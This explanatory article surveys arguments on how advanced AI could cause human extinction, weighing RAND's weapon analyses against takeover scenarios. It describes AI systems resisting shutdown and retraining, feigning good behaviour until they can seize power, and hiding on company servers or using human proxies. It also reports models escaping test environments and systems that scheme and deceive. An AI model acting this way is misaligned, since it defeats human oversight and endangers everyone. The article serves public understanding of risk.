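# How Advanced AI Could Cause Human Extinction

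## What counts as extinction, and what kinds of route could lead to it?

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems lead to the death of every human being. People who study it disagree about how likely it is and what sequence of events could cause it. Some proposed routes are direct, meaning that an AI system itself plans or carries out the killing. Others are indirect, meaning that AI changes what people, states or markets do, and humanity dies out as a result.

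The best-known public warning dates from 30 May 2023, when a US non-profit released a single sentence with a long list of signatures. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records, the signatories wanted "the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies. Leaders of Meta did not sign. (Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, puts the statement in 2024 in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, which is a year too late.)

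One sentence is too short to describe a mechanism, and sceptics noticed the lack of one. AI Impacts' page *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, last revised in July 2024, lists "a dearth of examples of concrete scenarios" among its general reasons for doubt.

The question reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety by AI company staff since 2023. But this one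 came after a summer in which, as PBS reported, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Many readers had the same response. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" The blogger Sean Goedecke wrote, "Okay, but how?" In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, the Chicago Sun-Times columnist Neil Steinberg put the question to Google's chatbot Gemini and still had it after Gemini answered. Coxon conceded that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quoted that remark alongside the view of Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI risk council and regards such arguments as science fiction.

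### The basic terms

Most of the scenarios concern systems more capable than a chatbot that answers one question and stops. General AI is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some routes need neither, because a narrower system could be enough if it gave a murderous person an ability they lacked, or if an army let it control weapons.

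A misaligned system pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. The term does not imply malice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that the danger does not require a machine to become conscious and turn on its makers, as in the usual film plot. The danger depends on which actions serve the system's goal. Money, computing power and continuing to run are called instrumental goals because they help with almost any other goal. A system with an odd but harmless-sounding objective could come into conflict with people over them. The paper adds that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist being switched off. A takeover would occur if AI systems gained control over human affairs and people could not reverse it.

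### Three outcomes under one word

In the September 2026 debate, the common word for the bad outcome was "doom", and p(doom) is informal shorthand for a person's estimate of its probability. Axios noted that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

Extinction, in the strict sense, means that no human being remains alive. In a collapse without recovery, people survive but permanently lose the means to rebuild a working civilisation. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human influence over the future, though people may remain healthy and even comfortable. The term "existential catastrophe" covers all three. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses it for any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia.

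Evidence for one of these outcomes is not necessarily evidence for another. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, as Vermeer calculates in Scientific American, and he thinks a population of a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Proof that an AI system could help somebody make such a disease would therefore be proof of a route to mass death, but a case for extinction would also require a way to find and kill the survivors.

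Similarly, a severe collapse is not necessarily permanent. If every nuclear warhead in the world went off, governments and industry might fail across whole continents, but Vermeer's team expected survivors who could start again. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that two disasters with the same death toll could lead to very different futures if one of them spares the knowledge and organisation needed to rebuild. Even a century without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible.

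Disempowerment could happen without a disaster. Governments and companies could hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide better, until nobody has the skill or the legal means to take the decisions back. Everyone might be rich. A study showing that institutions were moving in this direction would be evidence about who holds power. Concluding that anybody would die would require a further argument about how the systems would use that power.

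Specialists sometimes keep these steps apart, though headlines rarely do. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in the week of the alarm, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it". He added, "If that happens then most people could die." He expects the loss of control in that case, but describes the deaths of most people only as something that could follow. Hubinger, in the same week, was talking about all humans. Axios reported both men's statements in one article under the heading of extinction.

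Some writers on the long-term future would count descendants or other successors as a continuation of humanity, so that the end of the biological species need not be the end of everything valuable about it. This view affects what we think would be lost, but not whether extinction, defined as the death of every human being, has taken place.

### What a complete argument has to show

Since people live on every continent and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, an argument for extinction has to do more than describe the start of something terrible. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the chain that it has to complete. An engineered plague can serve as the illustration:

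1. A hazard arises. An AI system, or a person using one, produces the design for a new pathogen.
2. The hazard has effects in the physical world. Somebody makes the pathogen and releases it.
3. The effects spread on a large scale, from one city to most countries.
4. Intervention fails. Quarantines leak, and vaccines come too late or do not work.
5. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, with most people dead and services gone.
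6. Survival fails too. The disease, or something else, reaches the island communities and the people who sealed themselves off at the first news.

Each step needs its own argument, from evidence or theory, and the relevant evidence differs greatly between steps. A laboratory test of what an AI model knows about virology is relevant to the first step. The fourth step depends on public health, and the sixth on geography and how small groups live after supply chains have collapsed. Even a very impressive result on the first step is not evidence for the sixth, though much public argument about AI extinction treats it as if it were. The sequence is only a guide, since some routes skip a step or start partway through, and extinction could come during the catastrophe instead of after it. Preventing a step that one route requires stops that route but leaves the others open.

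The same point has a simple mathematical form. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Let C be an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, let E be extinction, and let Q be the conditional probability that humanity avoids extinction given C. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Some invented numbers show how much the first term depends on Q. If the chance of the catastrophe were 20 percent, and humanity's chance of avoiding extinction afterwards (Q) were 95 percent, the first term would be 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent. Someone who agreed about the catastrophe but put Q at 50 percent would get 10 percent. These two people could agree on everything about AI and disagree only about how hard it is to kill the last survivors. The formula follows from the rules of probability and does not assume that the events are independent, but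 the numbers and causes have to come from elsewhere. The result also means little without a time limit, because survivors who last ten years may not last two hundred.

The second term, extinction without any catastrophe, is easy to overlook. Sienicki and Sienicki, whose version of the formula covers all three outcomes together, include it mainly because of disempowerment. In that case, authority passes to AI systems, human influence erodes, and the means of restoring it disappear. The most obvious way for extinction to happen without a catastrophe is for people to stop having enough children to sustain the population, which could then die out without anyone dying before old age.

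### Sorting the routes

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted AI dangers into four categories by kind of cause. Malicious use is intentional, as when terrorists or governments use AI to cause large-scale harm. The AI race is structural, because competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidental, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to the Chernobyl and Challenger space shuttle disasters. An AI company might, for example, leak a dangerous model or have it stolen. Rogue AIs are an internal risk, which comes from the difficulty of controlling a system more intelligent than people. Each category is a place where someone could intervene, and the categories affect one another. Severe malicious use, for instance, could destabilise society and so raise the other risks. The classification covers catastrophes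 in general, including those short of extinction.

A later scheme, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), deals specifically with the killing of humanity. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote it because so many people responded to extinction warnings with "But how?". It uses a decision tree that first separates events by whether there was an intent to kill. Events without that intent are classed as unintentional, and the rest are divided by who had it: a state, another institution such as a company, individuals, or an AI system.

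That gives five categories, and any mass killing that involves AI must fall into at least one of them, because the killing is either intended or not. If it is intended, the intent must belong to people or to machines, and people act through a state, through another organisation, or as individuals. A case can still fit several categories, as when a government starts a war and a company joins in, so Critch and Tsimerman assign each scenario to the first category on their list that fits.

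"Intent" here covers an intent to kill anyone, even if nobody wants humanity dead. Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a person who sets out to murder one victim and kills a crowd has committed mass murder. A war that two governments start for ordinary reasons therefore counts as intentional killing by states if it kills nearly everybody.

The tree is exhaustive as a matter of logic, so it is a useful check that no kind of killer is missing. It doesn't show whether anything in a given category could really happen. Critch and Tsimerman address that question with a short story for each branch, and each story has to complete the chain of links on its own.

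The tree is also exhaustive only for killings. It omits infertility and falling birth rates on the ground that killing is more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent, though the paper includes an apology in case the omission is a mistake. The omission is a real gap in a survey of extinction, since a species can end without anyone being killed. The paper's term "omnicide" is also looser than extinction, because it covers the killing of all or almost all humans. Some of the paper's stories end with most people dead, which in the terms used above is one link short of extinction.

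The five branches do not match the division between direct and indirect routes exactly, but they come close:

| Who intends to kill | Route | Nearest category in Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Mostly indirect | AI race, organisational risks |
| A state | Indirect, or mixed if AI systems run the weapons | AI race, malicious use |
| Another institution | Indirect, or mixed if AI systems run the weapons | AI race, malicious use |
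| Individuals | Indirect, or mixed if AI systems plan the attack | Malicious use |
| An AI system | Direct | Rogue AIs |

The mixed cases occur because one party can intend a killing and another carry it out. In an automated war, for example, governments decide to fight and AI-controlled drones do the shooting. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between harm that AI drives, harm that AI enables, and harm that arises from whole organisations, and they also warn that their categories overlap.

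The top row includes the word "mostly" because of a case Goedecke describes, in which a superintelligent system might kill everyone in passing, the way people with nothing against ants pave over an anthill to build a road. A strict reading of the first question on the tree would make this an unintentional killing, although a machine does all of it and the route is as direct as any. Critch and Tsimerman put a similar case, in which AI systems harvest living things, including people, for materials, under intentional killing by AI. The classification depends on whether knowing that people will die, and going ahead, counts as intending their deaths.

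## What physical means could kill every human being?

Human extinction requires a physical cause that reaches every inhabited place, whether or not anyone intends it. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation in May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon looked for such a cause. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Vermeer summarized their answer in Scientific American, writing that it would be very hard, though not completely out of the question. The difficulty depends a great deal on the weapon.

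### RAND's hypothesis and method

The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started out sceptical. They knew of forecasts that often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, and doubted that such numbers helped anyone make policy. So they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected the hypothesis to hold because humans are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

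RAND researchers took three threats that people commonly regard as existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and worked out how an AI might exploit each one and what would get in its way. They counted an attempt as successful only if it killed every human being. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls this wargaming, but it was an analysis of scenarios.

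One good scenario would refute the hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it, because a fourth threat might work where three did not. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, even if the risk is serious. A scenario with a one in five chance of killing everybody would not be enough.

### Nuclear war

Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team considered a scenario in which an AI somehow launched all of them. The explosions could not hit everyone directly, because people live too far apart, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland with radiation.

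In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years, so crops fail and people starve. The team found that even an AI that aimed nuclear weapons at the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Climate modellers disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a literature review from the University of Cambridge, compares the findings of two teams. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, and one between India and Pakistan more than 2 billion. Reisner and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that less soot would form and spread, with milder effects. Even under the higher estimate, perhaps 3 billion people would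 survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

A commission of *The Lancet*, a medical journal, was less reassuring. It assessed 17 threats to health this century and judged that two had "extinction potential" (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). One was nuclear conflict followed by famine. The other was malicious AI, including its use to create bioweapons. The commission considered both improbable. "Potential" is a much weaker word than "conclusively", so the commission and the RAND team may disagree less about nuclear war than their verdicts suggest.

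This reasoning assumes arsenals of roughly today's size, but the world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. The online essay *nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* drew a comment on this point, and its author agreed to limit the claim to present arsenals, since more weapons, or different ones, could make extinction significantly more likely.

The RAND team also asked how an AI could start such a war. A government might build AI models into its launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people in charge with false political messages or falsified technical data, or it might break into the control systems. According to ABC News, the team judged that strict safeguards rule this out "at present", but that the answer could change if governments let AI into the decision chain. Overall, the team could find "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction"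 with nuclear weapons.

### Disease

Disease has rarely driven a species to extinction. It contributed to 3.7 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, according to figures ÓhÉigeartaigh collects. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of humanity. The epidemics that European colonists carried to the Americas killed an estimated 90 percent of the indigenous population, but some people survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached.

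Those two conditions multiply. If N is the world's population, r the share of people who catch the disease and f the share of those who die of it, then:

Survivors = N × (1 − r × f)

With N at 8.2 billion and every person infected (r = 1), the formula gives these numbers:

| Share of infected people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 820 million |
| 99 percent | 82 million |
| 99.99 percent | 820,000 |
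| 99.9999 percent | 8,200 |

The third row is Vermeer's example, and even the fourth leaves more than the few thousand people he regards as enough.

The table assumes that everyone is infected, which would tend to overstate the deaths. If a disease killed everyone who caught it but missed one person in a thousand, 8.2 million people would survive. Beyond a certain point, a deadlier disease would kill no more people, because the remaining survivors were never infected.

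Communities that the disease never reached would be a greater obstacle to extinction than people whose bodies resisted it. Resistant people would be scattered at random, and at 99.99 percent mortality a town of 10,000 would have about one survivor. People who escaped exposure would mostly be together, on an island or in a remote valley, with their families, tools and some idea of how to feed themselves.

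The RAND team came closest to treating AI as a serious extinction threat when it considered engineered disease. The researchers concluded that somebody probably could design a combination of pathogens with a lethality of nearly 100 percent, and that an attacker could use AI to spread them quickly around the world. But they could not see how the attack would reach communities that would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. The Sociable quotes them as unable to determine whether the scenario is a likely extinction risk or to rule it out. ABC News reports that humans, not an autonomous AI, would still oversee and carry out the attack in this scenario.

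The argument that isolated communities would survive a pandemic assumes they would have warning of it. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes work by Gopal and colleagues on a "stealth" pandemic, in which most of humanity is infected before anyone has symptoms. Without symptoms to warn them, towns would close their roads too late. Some groups have so little contact with outsiders that they might still escape infection, and Gopal and colleagues present the scenario as a route to the collapse of civilisation rather than to extinction. But it weakens the assumption that isolated communities would "inevitably" survive.

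Experts disagree widely about how likely an engineered pandemic is to cause human extinction. Snyder-Beattie and Millett, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, called extinction mainly from such a pathogen extremely unlikely. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century.

### Deliberate warming

Ordinary climate change did not meet RAND's standard. If an AI only sped up carbon emissions, Vermeer's team expected people to move to wherever they could still live, at the poles if necessary. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and fellow philosopher William MacAskill also consider the direct risk of extinction very low. Kemp and colleagues object that researchers have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". In one model, carbon dioxide at about three times today's level broke up a type of low cloud that cools the planet, which added another 8°C of warming.

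But carbon dioxide is a fairly weak greenhouse gas. Industry can make others that trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The RAND team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce every year, would heat the Earth until no part of it was habitable.

Unlike the other two weapons, warming of this kind would not require anyone to find the survivors, because the heat would reach remote valleys and islands along with everywhere else and would outlast the food in any shelter. The RAND report therefore called it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". This is the report's strongest physical case, but AI's role in it is the least obvious of the three, and the report said it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in bringing the warming about.

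The main obstacle for an attacker would be hiding the purpose, activities and effects of enormous chemical production from international monitoring. The comparison with plastic shows that an industry of the necessary size is feasible, but also suggests how hard it would be to overlook. If governments still worked and could shut factories down, they would probably detect the production well before the planet became uninhabitable, but the gases already released would stay in the air for a long time.

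### Whether a few thousand people could carry on

Much of the case against extinction depends on Vermeer's remark that a few thousand survivors would be enough to prevent it. He doesn't derive that number, and ÓhÉigeartaigh's review doesn't give a minimum either. ÓhÉigeartaigh does say that a catastrophe could cause extinction without killing everyone at the start, if the survivors cannot feed themselves or reproduce.

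We have little historical evidence about what could kill every human. The eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago used to be the standard example of a disaster that nearly ended our species, but more recent evidence makes this unlikely. Supervolcanoes may therefore be less dangerous than Toba suggested, but we also lose a well-known example of humanity recovering from a small number of survivors.

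The long survival of early humans is some evidence that people can live through natural hazards without modern technology. From the record of the genus *Homo*, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year. But early humans were spread over large areas and grew up living off the land, whereas many people today live in cities that would become uninhabitable soon after food and power stopped arriving. Baum warns that the estimate leaves out this fragility of modern civilisation. Survivors' prospects also can't be calculated from their number alone, because eight thousand people in a fishing archipelago would be much more likely to survive than eight thousand spread evenly across the continents.

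The RAND report warns that the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population survived, because that population would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster. It also accepts that a capable attacker might combine methods. A disease that killed fewer than 99 percent of people might be enough if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors had gathered.

Judging the weapons one at a time has a weakness, because each fell short for a reason that another might make up for. Nuclear weapons can't hit eight billion dispersed people, but they could hit a few hundred known settlements if another weapon had already killed everyone else. But each additional weapon requires the attacker to control another set of systems, and small groups in unknown places would remain hard to target. ÓhÉigeartaigh expects that if disease ever led to extinction, other causes would probably have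 contributed, but calls total extinction "a very high bar, even for multiple of these threats in combination".

### The four requirements

From the three cases Vermeer's team drew up a list of what an AI would need in order to exterminate humanity:

1. It must have extinction as an objective.
2. It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching missiles or the plants that make chemicals.
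3. It must be able to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. It must be able to keep operating without people to support it.

An AI would need all four of these to succeed, in the team's judgement, though having them would not guarantee success. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build such a system, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers are already working on more autonomous AI and have observed systems that scheme and deceive.

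The least obvious requirement is the ability to operate without people, which the AI would need in order to kill the survivors after society collapses. Suppose that a pandemic has killed 99 percent of humanity. About 82 million people are still alive, and the AI needs some way to find them, because the people most likely to survive are those who have isolated themselves. But the dead include most of the people who ran the power stations, delivered the fuel and replaced broken parts in the data centres. According to the RAND report, the infrastructure on which AI now depends would "almost certainly" shut down at this stage. The AI would then stop working before it had killed everyone.

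An AI that wanted everyone dead would have a reason to wait until machines could mine, build, repair and generate power without human hands, because until then it would need people to maintain the machines it relied on. But the longer it prepared, the more chances people would have to notice, so concealment would become more important.

The requirement that an AI outlive its human workforce does not apply equally to all three weapons. It applies most to the pandemic, because the AI would have to hunt down the survivors. It applies less to the gases, which would keep heating the planet after the last computer had failed. The Sociable's list of the report's minimum capabilities for the gases omits this requirement and includes only three: wanting extinction, organising the manufacture, and concealing it.

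An AI also may not need the objective of causing extinction. The RAND team held that warming on this scale could not happen unintentionally, because somebody would have to hide it from observers. That is true as long as some observers have the power to stop it. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a case like Goedecke's anthill, in which a highly capable AI gets around human oversight and alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes. Such a system could have a reason to change the atmosphere without wanting to kill anybody.

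Vermeer does not conclude that AI development should stop, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing the number of warheads, restricting the potent greenhouse gases and monitoring more closely for new diseases, which would help whether or not an AI was behind the threat. His case against stopping depends on a judgement about what people value and doesn't follow from the analysis of weapons.

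### Technologies that do not exist yet

Vermeer mentions people who expect a superintelligence to use something like nanotechnology, but his team analyzed only three familiar threats. These involve known quantities, so researchers can count warheads or compare a tonnage of gas with the output of the plastics industry, which they can't do for a weapon that has not been invented.

Leaving out weapons that have not yet been invented understates the risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies still to be developed "plausibly represent the greatest direct risk of human extinction". A team studying the same question in 1930 would have left out nuclear weapons, since nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. The AI in the more alarming scenarios is far better at science than any human, so it ought to have more weapons available than we do.

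In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards a kind of synthetic microbe that does not exist in nature. They thought it likely that such organisms would evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment. If that is right, staying away from other people would give much less protection than it does against an ordinary disease. Dockrill reports that the *Lancet* commission left this threat out of its assessment because nobody has created the organisms and it is too early to quantify the danger. That was reasonable for a quantitative study, but leaving out threats that cannot yet be measured will tend to underestimate the total danger.

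No evidence could count against an appeal to unknown weapons, and unknown defences are possible too. Any new weapon would still have to reach every inhabited place, and it would need materials, energy and somebody or something to make it. At most, the argument shows that RAND's three cases cannot serve as an upper limit on the danger.

### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on such dangers, published a reply a month after the RAND report. It too objected that nothing would limit an advanced AI to three weapons. Its more important objection was that the RAND team had imagined the wrong sequence of events.

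Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They use enough force to make resistance look pointless. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which by its figures killed 1,150 people, after which a country of 9 million surrendered. That is about one death for every 7,800 inhabitants. If an AI could take over human affairs in a similar way, by force or by manipulating what people believe, it would not have to kill people before quarantines could protect them. On this view, the loss of control is the decisive event, because the AI could bring about extinction afterwards by any means and over any length of time.

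Most of RAND's obstacles are things that people do, so they would look very different after an AI takeover. People guard the launch systems, monitor the atmosphere, close borders and make vaccines. An AI in charge could dismiss the guards and switch off the monitors. It would already control the physical systems, and it would have less need to hide or persuade because it could give orders. It could keep people working for as long as it needed them and have them build the machines that would replace them. It could also enlarge the nuclear arsenal. A takeover would therefore make three of the four requirements easier to meet, but it would not make an AI more likely to have the fourth, the objective of causing extinction.

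The absence of a deadline matters as much as the power. Let h be the chance in any one year that such an AI brings about extinction, and suppose that h stays the same from year to year. The chance that it has happened after t years is then:

1 − (1 − h)^t

If h were 1 percent, to pick a number for illustration, the result would be about 63 percent after a century. Means too slow or unreliable for a surprise attack might be enough for a ruler that nobody could remove. Searching every valley and island for survivors is close to impossible in the weeks after a pandemic begins, but much more feasible over fifty years.

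The comparison with Rotterdam is weaker than the argument it is meant to illustrate. The German army had already invaded, and the Dutch could expect most of their people to survive under occupation. People who knew that their new ruler intended to kill them all would not have that reason to surrender, so an AI would have to conceal that intention or form it later. The occupation also ended after five years because the Netherlands had outside allies, which humanity as a whole would not have.

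A defender of the RAND study could also say that the Observatory has changed the subject. Vermeer's team asked which tools could kill everyone, while the Observatory's argument depends on whether an AI could gain that much power and whether it would then have any reason to kill people. The Observatory proposes no new tool and identifies no error in the team's calculations about warheads or farmland.

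RAND's findings give good reason to think that an AI would struggle to exterminate humanity by suddenly attacking a world that could still defend itself. They are much less reassuring about an AI that had already taken away that ability.

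## How could an AI take power from people?

RAND's obstacles would matter much less to an AI that had already taken control. The usual argument that an AI could do so has four steps:

1. Developers train AI systems to pursue goals over long periods, because such systems do useful work.
2. The systems end up with goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. Almost any such goal gives a system reason to gather resources, keep running and stop people from changing it.
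4. People get in the way, and the system is capable enough to win.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides much the same reasoning into six premises. Its most confident defenders work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They think superintelligence would kill everyone whatever its builder intended, because nobody knows how to reliably give such a system a particular goal.

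### Goals that nobody intended

"Goal" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. The chess program Stockfish finds moves that lead towards a win whatever its opponent does, even though it has no desire to win. MIRI's researchers expect similar persistence from any AI that can finish long, complicated work, because a system that stopped at the first obstacle could not run an engineering project. Companies would pay a great deal for an AI that could run one, so they train for persistence.

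Engineers train a modern AI by letting an algorithm adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. They can't yet tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. Sometimes the score also fails to measure what the developers want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a program that learned to play a racing game. Its developers rewarded it for points, expecting it to win races, but it went round in circles collecting points instead.

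Specialists call this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the developers rewarded the wrong thing. MIRI's researchers worry more about failures of inner alignment, where a system could acquire some other goal that happened to earn the reward during training, even if the reward was perfect. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants but gave people a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to food until people invented junk food. The comparison is imperfect, since developers can examine and retrain a system, which natural selection could not do.

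MIRI argues that testing an AI when it has no chance of seizing power shows developers only how it behaves when it has no chance. A system that intended to take over would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed. The first real test would therefore come when the AI was able to take power, and if it failed that test, people could not correct the problem and try again.

Other safety researchers accept that the two situations differ, but deny that this makes failure likely. Crash tests are good evidence about cars because the cars on the road are nearly identical to the ones tested. Satellites are harder to test, since engineers can put the parts in a vacuum chamber but can't remove gravity, yet many satellites work the first time. If AI improved gradually, developers might catch scheming in systems too weak to get away with it, and learn which remedies keep working in later generations.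 We think this is a fair reply to the claim that testing is worthless, but it holds only if companies have time to study what they find and would stop if the remedies failed.

### Why an odd goal could lead to conflict

Suppose an AI has acquired a goal that its developers did not intend. It can't achieve that goal if they switch it off, and it will probably achieve less of it if they retrain it to pursue a different one. More money and computing power would help it succeed. The AI could therefore resist its developers and seek resources without an instinct for survival. The chess program Stockfish captures pieces because it is more likely to win when its opponent has fewer, and a capable AI could stop people from interfering because that makes it more likely to achieve its goal.

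MIRI's researchers think that a superintelligence would win the resulting conflict easily. They imagine it as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, and so do about 190 years of thinking in a week. They admit that technology would not advance at the same rate, because experiments would still take time. They expect a superintelligence to plan as the builders of space probes do, with simulations and few physical tests, and to prefer very small machines or microbes that it could test quickly. It could also prepare several attempts at once and hide them until one was ready.

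The case is weakest here, because its defenders can't say which technology would be decisive. They reply that a person who loses to the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves either. This is true, but we know from many games that Stockfish wins, and nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with a civilisation.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes agents that could do hours of programming unaided and an Anthropic model, Mythos, whose hacking ability it puts at the level of a nation state. Hacking could help an AI acquire money and computers, but that is still far from the power to defeat every government.

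### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems of roughly human ability, not just superintelligent ones, might be able to take power from people if there were a huge number of them. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so the hardware that trained the first human-level AI could then run an enormous number of copies.

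Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036. Training takes 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so:

Copies that could run for a year = 10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million

Karnofsky estimates that "several hundred million" copies of an AI could run at once. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Each copy could do whatever a skilled person can do remotely from a computer. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

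The result is sensitive to the inputs. Karnofsky's running cost is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times its central estimate of what developers could afford in 2036. Changing these one at a time gives:

| Operations to train | Operations per second for one copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
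| 10^29 | 10^15 | 3.2 million |

Even the number of copies in the bottom row is larger than any company's workforce. But that many copies would not outnumber humanity, so the argument would depend much more on how fast their population could grow. Karnofsky notes that if human-level AI came later, as in the report's central forecast, the training run would be bigger and there would be more copies. There would be fewer if AI could match people only by doing a great deal of extra computation on each problem, as developers have increasingly had their systems do.

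One objection is that a company might spend its whole budget on training an AI and have no money left to run copies of it. Karnofsky replied that the company would easily raise as much again once its speculative project had produced something so valuable. It would need more money to rent machines, but it could run copies on any it already owned.

People could also turn the servers off, so an AI would need computers that people couldn't reach or didn't know about. Karnofsky suggests that it might persuade, pay or threaten human allies to rent servers in their own names. It might also hide its activity on a company's own machines, so that staff believed they were watching ordinary work. He thinks a modest amount of secure property would be enough to start. This part of the argument is more speculative than the arithmetic, since it assumes that a large conspiracy could grow for months without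 anyone finding it.

It is also not obvious that the copies would act together. No person or firm rules the world today, and competing AI systems might restrain one another as competing companies do. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AI systems would not help people if those systems had more in common with each other than with us. That is most plausible for copies of one model. If they all aimed to bring about the same state of the world, any copy's success would serve the others equally well. But if each pursued its own rewards, their interests would conflict, and people might be able to play them off against each other.

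Slowing down would not necessarily make people safe. If governments allowed only a few human-level systems to run, one that escaped would find plenty of unused computing power and few rivals for it. In either case, warning signs would probably come first, as Karnofsky expects, but he points out that revolutions also have warning signs and can still go from calm to open fighting very quickly.

His calculation leaves two large questions open. The first is whether the systems would try to overthrow humanity, which he assumes in order to ask what would happen if they did. The second is how they would keep the power stations going. Hundreds of millions of AI remote workers would still need people for this until they had robots to replace them, and RAND's attacker faced the same difficulty.

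### AI that improves AI

The number of copies also matters because they could do AI research. In 1965 the computer scientist I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than people could design a still better machine, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this process into three links. More capable AI does more research work, this work adds to the total research effort, and more total effort produces more capable AI.

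Whether the process speeds up depends on how much of the gain survives a trip round the loop. Suppose that the first doubling of AI ability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is then:

12 × (1 − k^n) ÷ (1 − k) months

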